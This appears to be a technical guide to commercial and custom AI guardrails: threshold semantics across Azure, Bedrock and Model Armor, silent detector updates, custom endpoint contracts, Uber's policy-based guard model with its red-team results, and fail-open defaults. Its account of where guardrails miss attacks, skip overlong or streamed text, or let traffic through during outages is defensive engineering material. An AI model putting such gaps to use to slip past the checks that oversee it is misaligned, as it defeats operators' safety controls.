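- **Categories.** ServiceNow's own detectors sort offensive content into 16 categories, and Azure's main filters have four. If a company switches to Azure and its dashboard stops showing deceptive lending, the likeliest reason is that Azure has no such category.
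- **Maintenance warnings.** Google announces the retirement of an old detector inside the responses to ordinary checks. An adapter that discards everything except the result also discards the warning.

An adapter cannot add a check that the service lacks. For example, Model Armor has a filter for child sexual abuse material, while Microsoft tells customers they cannot use Azure AI Content Safety to detect illegal images of this kind.

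### "High" can be the strictest setting or the most lenient

The three services use the words "low", "medium" and "high" differently. The words can describe how bad a text is (severity), how sure the detector is (confidence) or how much the guardrail blocks (strictness).

Microsoft's thresholds are based on severity, so High flags only the most severe content. Google Cloud's are based on confidence, so High flags only high-confidence detections, while "low and above" also flags low-confidence ones. Google Cloud's *Model Armor v1beta API* reference states that a lower value means stricter enforcement.

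Amazon Bedrock's setting controls the filter's strength, so it runs in the opposite direction from Azure's. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, High blocks content that the detector considers harmful with low, medium or high confidence, while Low blocks only the high-confidence cases. However, AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* calls this setting a threshold in its setup steps. An administrator who knows Azure might choose Low to be strict and get Bedrock's most lenient active filter.

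In an invented example, one message is a mild insult that every detector identifies with certainty. Another may be a veiled death threat, which would be severe if real, but the detectors cannot identify it with certainty. In this example, Azure rates the second message as high severity.

| Setting | Certain but mild insult | Possible death threat |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, Low | Flagged | Flagged |
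| Azure, High | Passed | Flagged |
| Bedrock, Low | Flagged | Passed |
| Bedrock, High | Flagged | Flagged |
| Model Armor, Low and above | Flagged | Flagged |
| Model Armor, High | Flagged | Passed |

An adapter can correct the direction of the scale by swapping Low and High for Bedrock, but it can't convert a severity level into a confidence level. At Low, Bedrock flags the insult and passes the threat, which no Azure threshold does. Neither Bedrock nor the third service has a setting that flags the threat but passes the insult.

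In ServiceNow, a low threshold "casts a wider net", in MdKamranA's words, whichever provider is active. For that to be true on Bedrock, Guardian has to translate Low into High. MdKamranA doesn't explain how Guardian does this or how it handles the difference between severity and confidence. After changing providers, an administrator should therefore send the same test messages at each setting and compare the results with the old provider's.

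### What the customer gains

The best reason to use a third-party service is that attackers keep changing their methods, and the supplier's staff keep up with them. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history*, Google introduced a new model for detecting prompt injection in May 2026, upgraded its harmful-content filters in July, and improved the detection of hidden instructions and attacks on tool calls in November. A company with its own detector would have had to collect the new attacks and retrain the detector itself. Google gives no error rates for its updates, so a customer can't tell how large the improvements are without testing.

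Setup is also quick. A ServiceNow customer chooses a provider from a list and can preview the result before going live. A developer who calls one of the services directly needs an account and a few lines of code.

Companies that already use a cloud safety service can keep their existing rules. A customer can give ServiceNow an API key, a code that identifies the customer's account with Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Guardian then sends its checks through that account, so the customer's word lists, thresholds and choice of region there also apply in ServiceNow. For example, a bank that has configured Bedrock to block the code names of pending mergers wouldn't have to enter them again.

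ServiceNow sets this up through its consultants. A customer should ask them which threshold takes precedence if Guardian's setting and the cloud account's setting differ, since MdKamranA describes both as applying. The customer should also ask who pays for the checks. ServiceNow adds no charge, but checks that run through the customer's own cloud account will presumably appear on that account's bill.

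### Where the text goes

With a third-party service, another company processes what employees and customers write. Microsoft's published terms for Azure address much of this privacy concern. *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety* states that Microsoft doesn't store the texts it checks, train on them or show them to its employees, and that the texts stay in the region the customer chose. Microsoft does store the customer's word lists, which may be sensitive if they contain the names of secret projects.

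These terms cover the guardrail but not the language model. Microsoft processes prompts to its hosted models within the customer's chosen geography, unless the customer uses a Global or DataZone deployment. A Swiss company could therefore keep the safety check in Switzerland while the same prompt goes abroad to reach the model. Anyone reviewing the data flow has to trace both routes.

Amazon makes customers choose between wider language coverage and certainty about where their text is checked. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* compares the two tiers of its content filters. The Classic tier covers English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier covers many more languages and handles prompt attacks better, but it uses cross-Region inference, so AWS may evaluate a text in a different region from the one that received it. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns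 that guardrails are ineffective in unsupported languages. A company whose staff write in German therefore needs the Standard tier and has to accept that some checks may run in another region. It can look up the possible destinations in AWS's *Supported Regions for cross-Region guardrail inference*.

Azure's coverage varies by language and region. Microsoft has tested its harm categories and Prompt Shields in eight languages, but its checks for copyrighted text and unsupported claims work only in English. Categories that customers train themselves also work well only in English. The service is available in 25 regions, but only East US has all nine features that Microsoft lists, and Germany West Central has four. A company that chooses a region for legal reasons could find that the check it wants isn't available there.

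A customer can reduce what the supplier receives in two main ways. It can mask names and numbers before sending the text, although that may remove evidence the detector needs. It can also run Microsoft's detectors for harmful text, harmful images and prompt attacks on its own machines, using software packages called containers. The containers are still in preview, and Microsoft says they don't meet its usual requirements for stability and support. Customers also need Microsoft's approval to run them without an internet connection.

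Capacity limits can become a problem before location does. Azure's standard tier accepts 1,000 text checks every ten seconds. Google's Model Armor accepts 1,200 requests a minute by default, enough for 600 exchanges if the application checks both prompt and response. If an agent makes ten tool calls per task and the application also checks each call and each result, the task needs 22 checks, and the same limit allows only about 54 tasks a minute. Customers can ask Google for a higher limit, ideally before launch.

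### Detectors that change while the settings stay the same

Suppliers reveal little about how their detectors work. Microsoft describes an ensemble of classification models, and Google describes a combination of rules, machine-learning models and reasoning models. Neither description would help an HR department explain to an employee why the assistant blocked a message. A customer can only test the detector from outside, and the results are valid only until the detector changes.

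AWS periodically and automatically updates the models behind Amazon Bedrock's guardrails, and it advises customers to keep testing. Each ApplyGuardrail request must specify a guardrail version, but that version apparently fixes only the customer's settings, not the model that applies them. Staying on the Classic tier avoids switching to the Standard tier's detectors, but AWS doesn't exempt Classic from the automatic updates.

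Azure customers get even less information about changes to the detector. Microsoft withdraws old versions of the programming interface 90 days after releasing a compatible new one, but this schedule covers the format of requests, not how the detector classifies content. Bedhiafi (2025), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum, wrote that there was no public changelog for the content filter on Azure's OpenAI models, which runs on Azure AI Content Safety, and that Microsoft didn't always announce updates.

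Lee's *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a complaint on the same forum, shows how this can affect a customer. Lee, an engineer at LG Electronics, reported that the filter had been blocking certain Korean requests as high-severity violence but now rated them low severity, although nobody at LG had changed the settings. One request asked for the latest IT news and another for news about Yemen. If Lee's account is right, the change was an improvement, because neither request is violent. But Lee couldn't tell whether it was an improvement, a fault or something temporary. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff suggested filter settings and closed the case without naming a cause. This single report doesn't prove that Microsoft changed the detector.

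Google is the only one of the three that documents a way to keep the detector from changing. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* explains that a template can specify a numbered version or one of two labels, Latest and Stable, whose versions can change. Stable is the default, but whenever Google promotes a newer version to Stable, every template with that label switches to it automatically, so only a version number keeps the detector fixed.

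Specifying a version number only delays the change to a new detector. When a new version becomes Stable, the old one remains available for 90 days. After that, Google checks the text with the Stable version even if the template still specifies the old one. In nearly all regions, templates that specify versions 1 or 2 will switch to version 3 on December 17, 2026. A careful customer would use the 90 days to test the new version on its own texts and adjust its thresholds.

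A new version can also keep changing for a while after its release. Google released version 3 in May 2026 and upgraded its harmful-content filters in July, so a customer who fixed a template to version 3 in June would have received a different filter a month later. The retirement date of the older versions implies that version 3 became Stable around September 18. Version 4, released in September, changed in November while it was still labelled Latest. Choosing a version that is already Stable is therefore safer.

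The version setting doesn't affect the filters for sensitive data and malicious links. Google also applies the Stable version to any project-wide minimum settings for Gemini. A customer who wants a fixed version for Gemini has to name a template in each request, and that template replaces the minimum settings.

For Azure and Bedrock, the best substitute for a fixed version is to send the service the same few hundred labelled texts every week and investigate when the verdicts change. At Bedrock's price, testing 500 texts of up to 1,000 characters each costs less than eight cents. The test finds a change only after it has happened, but that is better than learning about it from users.

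### When the model and its guardrail come from one company

By default, ServiceNow pairs Azure models with Microsoft's guardrail and Amazon models with Amazon's, which keeps the data flow simple. The cloud company already receives the prompt to run the model, so no additional company processes employees' messages. The text also takes a shorter path.

The pairing also makes the company more dependent on one supplier. A price rise, a contract dispute or an outage can affect the model and its guardrail together. If the company moves to another cloud, the default guardrail changes along with the model, so the company can't easily tell which of the two caused a rise in flagged answers.

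Using the same supplier twice may also add less protection than it seems to. Azure AI Content Safety powers Microsoft's default filters on the models it hosts. If those filters are active on a model that ServiceNow uses, a second check by the same service will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes, although a stricter threshold in one of the checks would still make some difference.

The dependence can extend to products that appear unrelated. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, added guardrails for harmful content and intellectual property to its agents in May 2026. Both run on Azure AI Content Safety, according to UiPath's *May 2026* (2026) release notes. A company with agents in UiPath, an assistant in ServiceNow and its own application on Foundry could list three guardrails in its risk register that all rely on one detector. If Microsoft updated that detector badly,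 all three could start missing the same texts at once.

Choosing a different supplier for the guardrail avoids this, since both Model Armor and Bedrock Guardrails can check text from models hosted elsewhere, but it means another company receives the text. That seems worthwhile for an agent that can move money or change records, where a shared blind spot could be expensive, but less so for a tool that summarises tickets. Different suppliers may still have similar blind spots, so the company should first test how often the two detectors miss the same content. It should at least ask each software supplier which detector its guardrail uses.

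### Scores without a verdict

In June 2026, Amazon introduced InvokeGuardrailChecks, an API that detects problems but leaves the customer to decide how to respond (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). An application can call it at any step of an agent's work. Each request lists the checks to run, so the customer doesn't have to create a guardrail first. The available checks cover harmful content, personal data, and three kinds of prompt attack (jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to extract the system prompt).

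The service returns severity or confidence scores between 0 and 1. It doesn't block, pass or redact anything, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*. Classmethod's code walk-through shows that, for personal data, the response also gives the position of each match, so the application can do the masking.

An HR assistant might use the scores like this, with invented thresholds:

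| Text | Check | Score | What the application does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's message | Prompt injection | 0.9 or more | Refuses the request |
| Employee's message | Prompt injection | 0.6 to 0.9 | Answers, but switches off tools that change records |
| Tool response | Prompt injection | 0.5 or more | Withholds the text from the model and asks a person |
| Final answer | Personal data | 0.7 or more | Masks the match |

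A guardrail with one strength setting and one action couldn't implement the second row, because the same detector triggers different actions at different scores. The third row has a lower threshold than the first because a tool response rarely needs to contain instructions for the model.

Separate checks can also save money because an application can leave out those that a step doesn't need. Through this API, content filters cost $0.07 per 1,000 text units and prompt attack detection costs $0.08. Together they cost $0.15, the same as Bedrock's ordinary combined filter. If an agent receives ten tool responses of 3,000 characters each per task, and the application checks them only for prompt attacks, checking a million such tasks would cost $2,400, compared with $4,500 for the combined filter.

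The customer takes on more work in exchange. A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of texts with that score break the rules, so the operator has to use labelled examples to find suitable thresholds. The API also has no guardrail version to record. If AWS updates its models and the scores of harmless tool responses rise from about 0.45 to 0.55, the assistant in the table will start sending those responses to a person. The operator can detect such a shift by logging the scores and tracking what share exceeds each threshold.

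The rules are also in each application's code, where a central safety team may find them harder to review than a shared guardrail. A programming mistake can mean that the application takes no action on a high score. According to AWS's *Quotas*, the service is available in only seven regions, including just two in Europe (London and Stockholm), and has a default limit of 1,500 requests a minute for each account and region. A company that can process text only in Frankfurt can't use the service.

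## What does it take to run a custom guardrail endpoint?

A custom endpoint lets a company write its own rules and decide when to update its detector. The platform sends each text to a web address the company controls, receives a verdict, and passes, changes or blocks the text accordingly.

The following exchange is an illustration, in a format that no product uses exactly. An HR assistant has written an answer that reveals a colleague's pay, and the platform sends it to the endpoint:

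```json
{
  "stage": "output",
  "text": "Jonas Weber earns 71,000 euros. The pay bands are on the HR page."
}
```

The endpoint replies:

```json
{
  "verdict": "modify",
  "category": "colleague_salary",
  "replacement_text": "I can't share a colleague's salary. The pay bands are on the HR page."
}
```

The stage (prompt or response) matters because a company may let employees ask about a colleague's pay but not let the assistant reveal it. The category goes into the log, and the user sees the replacement text instead of an error message. The platform and endpoint must use the same format for this information, called a contract, and each platform has its own.

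### Connecting an endpoint to ServiceNow

An administrator starts by creating a connection and credential alias, a stored record of how to reach the endpoint and log in to it. According to ServiceNow, the alias can hold a user name and password, OAuth 2.0 credentials or an API key.

The administrator next creates a transformer record, which contains two short JavaScript programs. One builds the request from the text, the threshold setting and the connection details. The other converts the endpoint's reply into ServiceNow's format, which has a "safety" heading for offensive content and a "security" heading for prompt injection. If the detector can't check for both in one request, the administrator creates a record for each.

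This format limits what a custom guardrail can do. A rule about salaries has to go under one of the two headings, so ServiceNow's dashboard may count a question about pay as offensive content. The format has no field for replacement text, so the endpoint can't use it to mask a name. The documented inputs also don't show whether the text is a prompt or a response, which makes it hard to write a rule that applies only to responses.

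A mistake in the second program can also disable the guardrail without producing an error message. If the endpoint returns "block" and the program checks for "blocked", ServiceNow never receives a flag. After every change to the endpoint or the program, the administrator should send a test text that breaks the rules.

The record also has a setting for the longest text the endpoint can handle. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, ServiceNow splits a 2,500-token text into three parts, and the endpoint judges each one separately. The limit should be as high as the detector allows, so that fewer texts are split and lose their context.

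Finally, the administrator selects the custom guardrail as the provider and activates it. Since ServiceNow allows only one active provider, the endpoint apparently replaces the platform's own detectors. A company that only wanted to add a salary rule would then also have to detect offensive content and prompt injection itself. The easiest solution is probably for the endpoint to call a guard model or a cloud safety service for those two checks and then apply the company's rule.

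### What three gateways send and accept

LiteLLM, Portkey and agentgateway are AI gateways that can send requests to a customer's endpoint before and after the model runs. Portkey and agentgateway call this a webhook, a request that one program automatically sends to another when something happens. The table draws on LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, Portkey's *Bring Your Own Guardrails* and agentgateway's *Custom webhooks*.

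| | LiteLLM | Portkey | agentgateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent before the model runs | Texts, images, the full list of messages, tool definitions and calls, user and team | The full request, and the last message as plain text | The messages, with their roles |
| Sent after the model runs | The response's text and tool calls, user and team | The full request and the full response | The response |
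| Expected reply | BLOCKED, NONE or GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED | A verdict of true (pass) or false | An "action" whose fields signify pass, mask or reject |
| Rewriting | Individual texts or whole messages | The entire request or response | The text of messages, but not in streamed responses |

The second row affects accuracy most, because some harmful answers look innocent without the question. An endpoint behind Portkey can judge the question and answer together, but one behind LiteLLM would have to store each prompt and match it to the response using the call's identifier.

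LiteLLM sends the endpoint more information about who is asking and what an agent is about to do. An endpoint could use the team's name to let payroll staff ask about salaries, or it could refuse a tool call that would delete data. agentgateway can also forward the user's identity in a header that the operator configures.

Rewriting a request is easy to get wrong. Portkey replaces the whole request with whatever the endpoint returns, so a program that masks a telephone number but doesn't copy the earlier messages into its reply erases them. If a reply to agentgateway adds or drops a message, the gateway rebuilds the request from that reply and discards any image the reply doesn't include. LiteLLM expects one replacement for each text it sent. On its interface for OpenAI's Responses format, it rejects the request if the endpoint instead returns one text per message and that count differs from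 the number of texts sent.

A gateway can mishandle a correct verdict if the endpoint returns it in the wrong format. agentgateway treats an extra field in a "pass" action, such as a score, as an error, and by default it then stops the request. An endpoint that added a confidence score to every passing text would therefore block all harmless traffic. TrueFoundry's gateway, in one of its modes, may treat an HTTP 400 error as a malfunction and allow a request that should have been blocked. TrueFoundry therefore advises endpoints to report a block as a successful reply with a negative verdict.

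Operators of agentgateway also have to switch on checks for streamed responses, which the gateway by default sends to the user without calling the endpoint. LiteLLM's interface is still in beta, so it may change.

One endpoint can serve models from several suppliers. According to agentgateway's *Webhook API reference*, the gateway converts the suppliers' different formats into one before it calls the endpoint.

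### Writing the policy

Connecting an endpoint takes much less work than building a good detector. The sample server in agentgateway's *Guardrail webhook guide* rejects any prompt containing the word "block", including the guide's test prompt, which asks for a method "to block inappropriate content".

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes Uber's custom guardrail, which checks the prompts and final answers of the company's customer-facing agents. It is meant to keep each agent to its job, so a ride-booking assistant should refuse requests for medical advice as well as attacks.

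Each agent's policy lists the kinds of requests and responses that are permitted and forbidden. A language model drafts the permitted list from the agent's code, tools and instructions. The guardrail then runs in log-only mode on real traffic, which reveals legitimate requests that the draft left out.

The team compared several ways to write the policy, using 2,000 test messages for four assistants (office work, Slack, banking and travel). The out-of-scope messages are mainly requests meant for a different kind of assistant, general off-topic questions, and answers that stray from the assistant's job, such as poems.

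| Policy given to the guard model | Out-of-scope messages caught | Attacks caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 57.3% | 92.6% | 3.7% |
| Forbidden list only | 14.5% | 87.2% | 8.7% |
| Permitted list, revised once | 93.5% | 97.0% | 3.6% |
| Both lists | 96.8% | 99.2% | 8.2% |

A forbidden list does badly on out-of-scope requests because nobody can list everything an assistant shouldn't do. Pal and colleagues conclude that using one alongside the permitted list isn't worth the extra false alarms. That seems right for a travel assistant, but a bank might accept twice as many refusals to stop most of the remaining attacks.

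The labels in this test follow the same permitted lists that the guardrail uses, so the results measure how well the model applies a policy, not whether the policy is good. The team had also revised the list after studying errors on these messages. When the team repeated the process and tested each revision on messages that hadn't been used to make it, accuracy was about the same, at 96%.

A policy must also cover requests that are partly legitimate, such as a hotel booking followed by an instruction to send the guest's passport number to a stranger. Uber's guard blocked 92.2% of such mixed messages. The share of legitimate messages it wrongly stopped is 3.6% if the owner wants mixed messages blocked, but 17.1% if the owner wants the legitimate part answered.

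### Choosing and hosting the detector

Uber wanted 90% of guardrail calls to finish in under 100 milliseconds, since users wait for both checks. Models behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces couldn't do this consistently because of network and serving delays. The team also considered a fine-tuned classifier, but it did worse on agents that weren't in its training data and needed retraining whenever the policy changed. The team therefore tested open models on Uber's own hardware:

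| Model | Legitimate requests approved | Out-of-scope requests approved | Attacks approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |

The ranges cover three samples of legitimate requests. On the random sample, the fastest model refused 33% of requests and the chosen model refused 1%. At 100,000 legitimate requests a day, the fastest model would save 14 milliseconds per check but refuse 32,000 more requests.

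The model Uber chose approved more attacks than any of the others. Qwen3-VL-30B approved fewer than half as many but took 55 milliseconds longer. A company whose assistant can transfer money might prefer the slower model.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is fast for its size because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The guard also saves time by writing a single token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of its input is the same instructions and policy context in every request, so the server can reuse most of the computation.

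In a later test of the serving system, 90% of calls met the target, which the median of 95 milliseconds couldn't show. They finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds at 5 to 50 requests a second on one accelerator chip. These times exclude the network, so an owner with a remote endpoint should measure the whole round trip.

The server also rejects any input longer than 4,096 tokens, which affects 2.1% of Uber's guardrail traffic. Uber reports a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% in production. If the application refuses the overlong inputs, those refusals alone would exceed the false-block rate, so Uber apparently doesn't count them in that rate. Pal and colleagues don't say how many interactions the production rates are based on.

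Other owners may need to plan capacity. The Kubernetes version of agentgateway opens at most 100 connections to an endpoint by default. This allows about 1,000 checks a second if each takes 0.1 seconds, but only 50 if each takes 2 seconds.

### Testing, updating and protecting it

The endpoint's owner needs labelled texts before launch to choose between detectors and, if the detector returns a score, to set a threshold. Uber keeps three sets: clear cases that every version must get right, attacks and borderline cases, and samples of real traffic. It never tests a policy change on the examples that prompted it. A company without labelled texts can start with ASSERT, a free tool that generates test scenarios from a written policy, introduced in Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026).

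Staff at Uber edit a copy of a policy, never the live version, and run the copy against all three test sets. If it passes, a person reviews it, and it runs in log-only mode before it starts blocking on a limited share of traffic. If something goes wrong, Uber restores the previous version. Because the policy is a separate file, staff can update one agent's rules without changing the software that runs the model.

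Finding errors in live traffic takes more work because nobody has labelled it. A stronger language model judges samples without being given the guardrail's verdict. People then review the cases where the two disagree and some where they agree. Reviewing only disagreements would miss any mistake that both models make.

The endpoint also needs protection, because it receives employees' and customers' messages. Portkey asks for a publicly accessible address, so the endpoint should reject any call that lacks a secret key. Otherwise an attacker could test wordings on it directly without the attempts appearing in the platform's log. agentgateway encrypts the connection if the address begins with "https://" or the operator adds encryption settings, but its basic example has neither.

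The policy should stay private too. Pal and colleagues had language models attack the guardrail, with several attempts each. When the attackers had the exact list of permitted requests, the guardrail still blocked more than 85% of the strongest model's attacks. In all other cases, it blocked at least 90%. The attacking models refused on 17% to 71% of first attempts, so a determined person might do better.

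### When the work pays off

The best reason to run a custom endpoint is to enforce a rule that no supplier's detector covers. Kang and colleagues found that Azure's filters missed nearly every violation of finance and HR conduct rules, and adjusting a filter's threshold cannot add a missing category. Uber's results also support writing specific rules, since a generic description of an agent left 43% of out-of-scope messages undetected.

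Privacy is only a limited reason to run a custom endpoint. If the detector runs on the company's own servers, no additional supplier receives the text, but a hosted platform such as ServiceNow already has it. The advantage disappears if the endpoint sends the text to a cloud model.

Saving money is rarely a good reason to run a custom endpoint. Amazon's content filters would cost $450 a month for the million exchanges in the previous section's example, about as much as a day or two of an engineer's time. Someone also has to be available when the endpoint breaks and keep up with new attacks, which a supplier's staff would otherwise track.

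The owner of a custom guardrail is also responsible for its gaps, because nobody else will test for them. Uber's evaluation doesn't cover instructions hidden in documents, harmful tool calls, or attacks spread over several messages, and its guardrail doesn't inspect tool calls. Uber could identify these gaps because it had a security team and a large test set. A small company that writes a policy quickly may not find out what its guardrail misses until something goes wrong.

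### Supplying a prompt instead of an endpoint

A company can write its own rules and let a platform run them. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a custom guardrail made up of a prompt of up to 5,000 characters and a language model that acts as the judge. Databricks sends the prompt and the text being checked to the judge and acts on the answer. The feature is in beta.

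To decide whether to block a text, the judge returns a true-or-false "flagged" value and a confidence between 0 and 1. The guardrail blocks any flagged text, whatever the confidence, so the owner can't set a confidence threshold and has to change the prompt to make the guardrail stricter or looser. A threshold would help little anyway, since Chegini and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence is unreliable. A guardrail can rewrite a text instead of blocking it.

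Databricks recommends narrow definitions, a few labelled examples and a separate prompt for each concern. Its sample prompt for off-topic questions begins by stating what is on topic, which fits Uber's finding that a list of permitted requests works best. Prompt authors shouldn't specify an answer format, because Databricks adds its own and a conflicting instruction can make the reply unreadable.

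The judge receives only the latest user message or the model's response, without earlier turns, the system prompt or tool calls. An instruction in its prompt such as "block this if the user has already asked twice" therefore can't work. Applications that stream their answers can't use this kind of output check.

Long prompts also cost money on every check. At four characters per token, a 5,000-character prompt uses about 1,250 tokens. Databricks allows three blocking guardrails before the model and three after it, so six prompts of the maximum length would use about 7,500 tokens per exchange, not counting the text being checked.

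This arrangement removes the work of hosting a server and maintaining a contract, but the owner still has to write the policy, test it and review its errors. The arrangement is better suited to a company with one or two unusual rules, such as a ban on discussing competitors, than to a company that needs to control agents' actions.

### Moving a policy to another platform

A company that changes platforms usually has to rewrite its guardrail connection. In June 2026, Microsoft introduced the Agent Control Specification, an open standard meant to let a policy move with the agent. Its central part is a manifest, a file that lists the points where checks run and the policy that applies at each.

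Microsoft gives the example of an email agent that must not write to people outside the company. The manifest contains one rule, which runs before a tool call and checks the recipient's address against the policy. The same manifest blocks the email in both a Python program and a Node.js program. A rule like this needs no language model because it only checks whether an address is internal.

The standard defines eight intervention points: the start and end of a session, user input, before and after each model call, tool calls, tool responses and final output. A policy can allow an action, warn about it, deny it or send it to a person for approval. A custom endpoint can supply evidence for the policy to use, such as a classifier's score.

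Moving to a new platform preserves the rule and its position, but not the detector's accuracy. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the same manifest gives the same verdict when it receives the same information. But if the new platform uses a different classifier, a threshold of 0.8 may catch far more or far less than before. The agent's software also has to supply any history a rule depends on, such as which confidential files the agent has opened, because the standard's software keeps no memory between checks.

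The standard is still in public preview, and details may change. The version in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit already handles redaction differently from the original. Microsoft did not name ServiceNow, LiteLLM, Portkey or agentgateway as launch partners for the standard, although LiteLLM supports ASSERT.

The Agent Control Standard, a rival with the same initials and a similar aim, appeared a few days earlier. It is coordinated by people at the security company Zenity and has three verdicts: allow, deny and modify. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, it is now part of the generative AI project of OWASP, a software security non-profit. Because "supports ACS" could refer to either standard, buyers should ask which one a product supports.

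Until platforms settle on a standard, an owner can get much of the benefit of one by keeping the policy and detector behind a single internal format and writing a small adapter for each platform. Moving from LiteLLM to Portkey would then require a new adapter and another round of tests, but the policy, test set and detector could stay the same.

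## What happens when the guardrail is slow or unavailable?

A detector can crash, lose its network connection or take too long to return a result. The software that called it can then fail open, which lets the text through unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks the text even if it is harmless.

This setting is separate from the choice between logging and blocking, which only matters once there is a verdict. TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* combines the two choices into three policies:

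| Policy | The detector finds a violation | The detector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | Block | Block |
| Enforce But Ignore On Error | Block | Let through |
| Audit | Log and let through | Let through |

Under the second policy, a guardrail could block an attack at 10:00 and let the same attack through at 10:05 because the detector's supplier has an outage. TrueFoundry recommends starting with Audit, then moving to the second policy, and using Enforce where compliance requirements are strict. agentgateway's audit mode is a fourth combination. It only logs violations, but by default it rejects traffic when the safety service fails, so a trial in this mode could take the application down.

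### Defaults differ, even within one company

Google's Gemini platform for developers skips Model Armor and continues with the request if Model Armor is unreachable, has an error or isn't available in that region. A company could choose "inspect and block" and still have no protection in some regions. In that mode, the platform reports configuration errors, such as a missing permission or an exhausted quota, according to Google Cloud. A request fails if it names a template that doesn't exist in the region.

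Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for employees, uses the same detector but lets the administrator choose whether it fails open or closed. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*, it fails closed if someone sets it up through the API without choosing a mode. In the web console, administrators must turn off a toggle to make it fail closed, which suggests that the console defaults to failing open.

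On Azure, a request completes without filtering if the content filter is down or can't finish in time. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* shows that the application still receives HTTP 200, the normal code for success. The filter results then include an error called "content_filter_error", which Microsoft advises developers to check for. An application can fail closed by discarding any answer that comes with this error, but only if it hasn't already shown the answer to the user.

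Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, can request approval from a company's own security endpoint before each tool call. By default, the tool runs if the endpoint returns an error or doesn't respond within one second. An administrator can choose to block the call instead, but according to a note in Microsoft's documentation, the tool always runs when the response is late. Testing with a deliberately slow endpoint would show whether the blocking setting works for late responses. The feature is still in preview.

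The gateway described in LangWatch's *Guardrails* fails closed by default, with separate opt-outs for prompts and responses. It always fails open on streamed chunks, because LangWatch considers a stalled stream worse than an occasional unchecked chunk. The opt-out's label is confusing, because switching on "Default-block on evaluator failure" makes the guardrail fail open.

Grafana's *Set up guards* describes a software kit that fails open unless the developer changes the setting. Grafana's redaction of stored conversations instead rejects a record if it has no redaction rules to apply, and the sender can retry later. The different defaults make sense because delaying a record does much less harm than leaving a user without an answer.

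Defaults can also differ between detectors on one gateway. LiteLLM fails closed by default for custom endpoints (*Generic Guardrail API*) and the Palo Alto Networks detector (*PANW Prisma AIRS*), but fails open for the Gray Swan detector (*Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*). A company that replaces one detector with another could reverse its failure policy without noticing.

### Failures that the gateway can't detect

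Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* describes a detector of personal data and passwords that has two failure settings. The first applies when the LiteLLM gateway can't reach Fiddler's endpoint, and by default it fails closed, blocking the text. The second applies when the endpoint is reachable but the detection model behind it times out or crashes. By default this one fails open, and the endpoint sends LiteLLM the same reply it sends for harmless text. A company using the detector has to have both set to "closed" if it wants no text to go through unchecked.

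Long messages can cause the same problem without any outage. Fiddler scans up to 50,000 characters per request by default. When it fails open, it skips any ordinary message text beyond that limit. An employee who pastes in a long configuration file with a password near the end would get no warning.

Some fail-open settings are too broad. NeuralTrust's applies to every unsuccessful reply, including those caused by a bad key or an exhausted quota. An outage usually ends by itself, but an expired key could leave the guardrail off for weeks. LiteLLM has a narrower setting that fails open only for network errors, timeouts and three server error codes, so an expired key would still stop the traffic. This is a better choice for a company that wants to keep working through outages. LiteLLM's other setting ignores all guardrail errors, so it has the same weakness as NeuralTrust's.

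### How much downtime a guardrail adds

Suppose a model and its guardrail are each available 99.9% of the time. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so each is down for about 43. If the guardrail fails closed, users get answers only when both are working. If the two fail independently, the share of time when both work is:

0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001

The service is then down for about 0.2% of the month, or 86 minutes. If the guardrail fails open, users lose only the 43 minutes when the model is down, but another 43 minutes of traffic goes unchecked.

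A shared supplier changes the result because one fault may take down both. If *m* is the model's downtime, *g* the guardrail's and *b* the time when both are down, then:

lost when failing closed = *m* + *g* − *b*

unchecked when failing open = *g* − *b*

| Guardrail downtime that overlaps with the model's | Lost, failing closed | Lost, failing open | Unchecked, failing open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none (independent) | 86 minutes | 43 minutes | 43 minutes |
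| Half | 65 minutes | 43 minutes | 22 minutes |
| All | 43 minutes | 43 minutes | 0 minutes |

These figures improve if the guardrail and the model share a supplier, because a guardrail outage does no extra damage while the model is down too. The advantage disappears if the company switches to another supplier's model during the outage but keeps the same guardrail. The backup model then answers unchecked for up to 43 minutes if the guardrail fails open, or can't be used if it fails closed. A backup model therefore needs a guardrail that doesn't depend on the first supplier.

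Suppliers may promise less than 99.9% availability. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* sets a target of 99.5% for generating text, which allows 216 minutes of downtime a month. Adding an independent guardrail that has 99.9% availability and fails closed would raise that to 259 minutes. The remedy for a missed target may be only a credit towards the customer's bill, as in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement*. For Gemini Enterprise, queries blocked while Model Armor is in use don't count against Google's target in either failure mode, so a company whose guardrail fails closed would apparently get no credit for the extra downtime.

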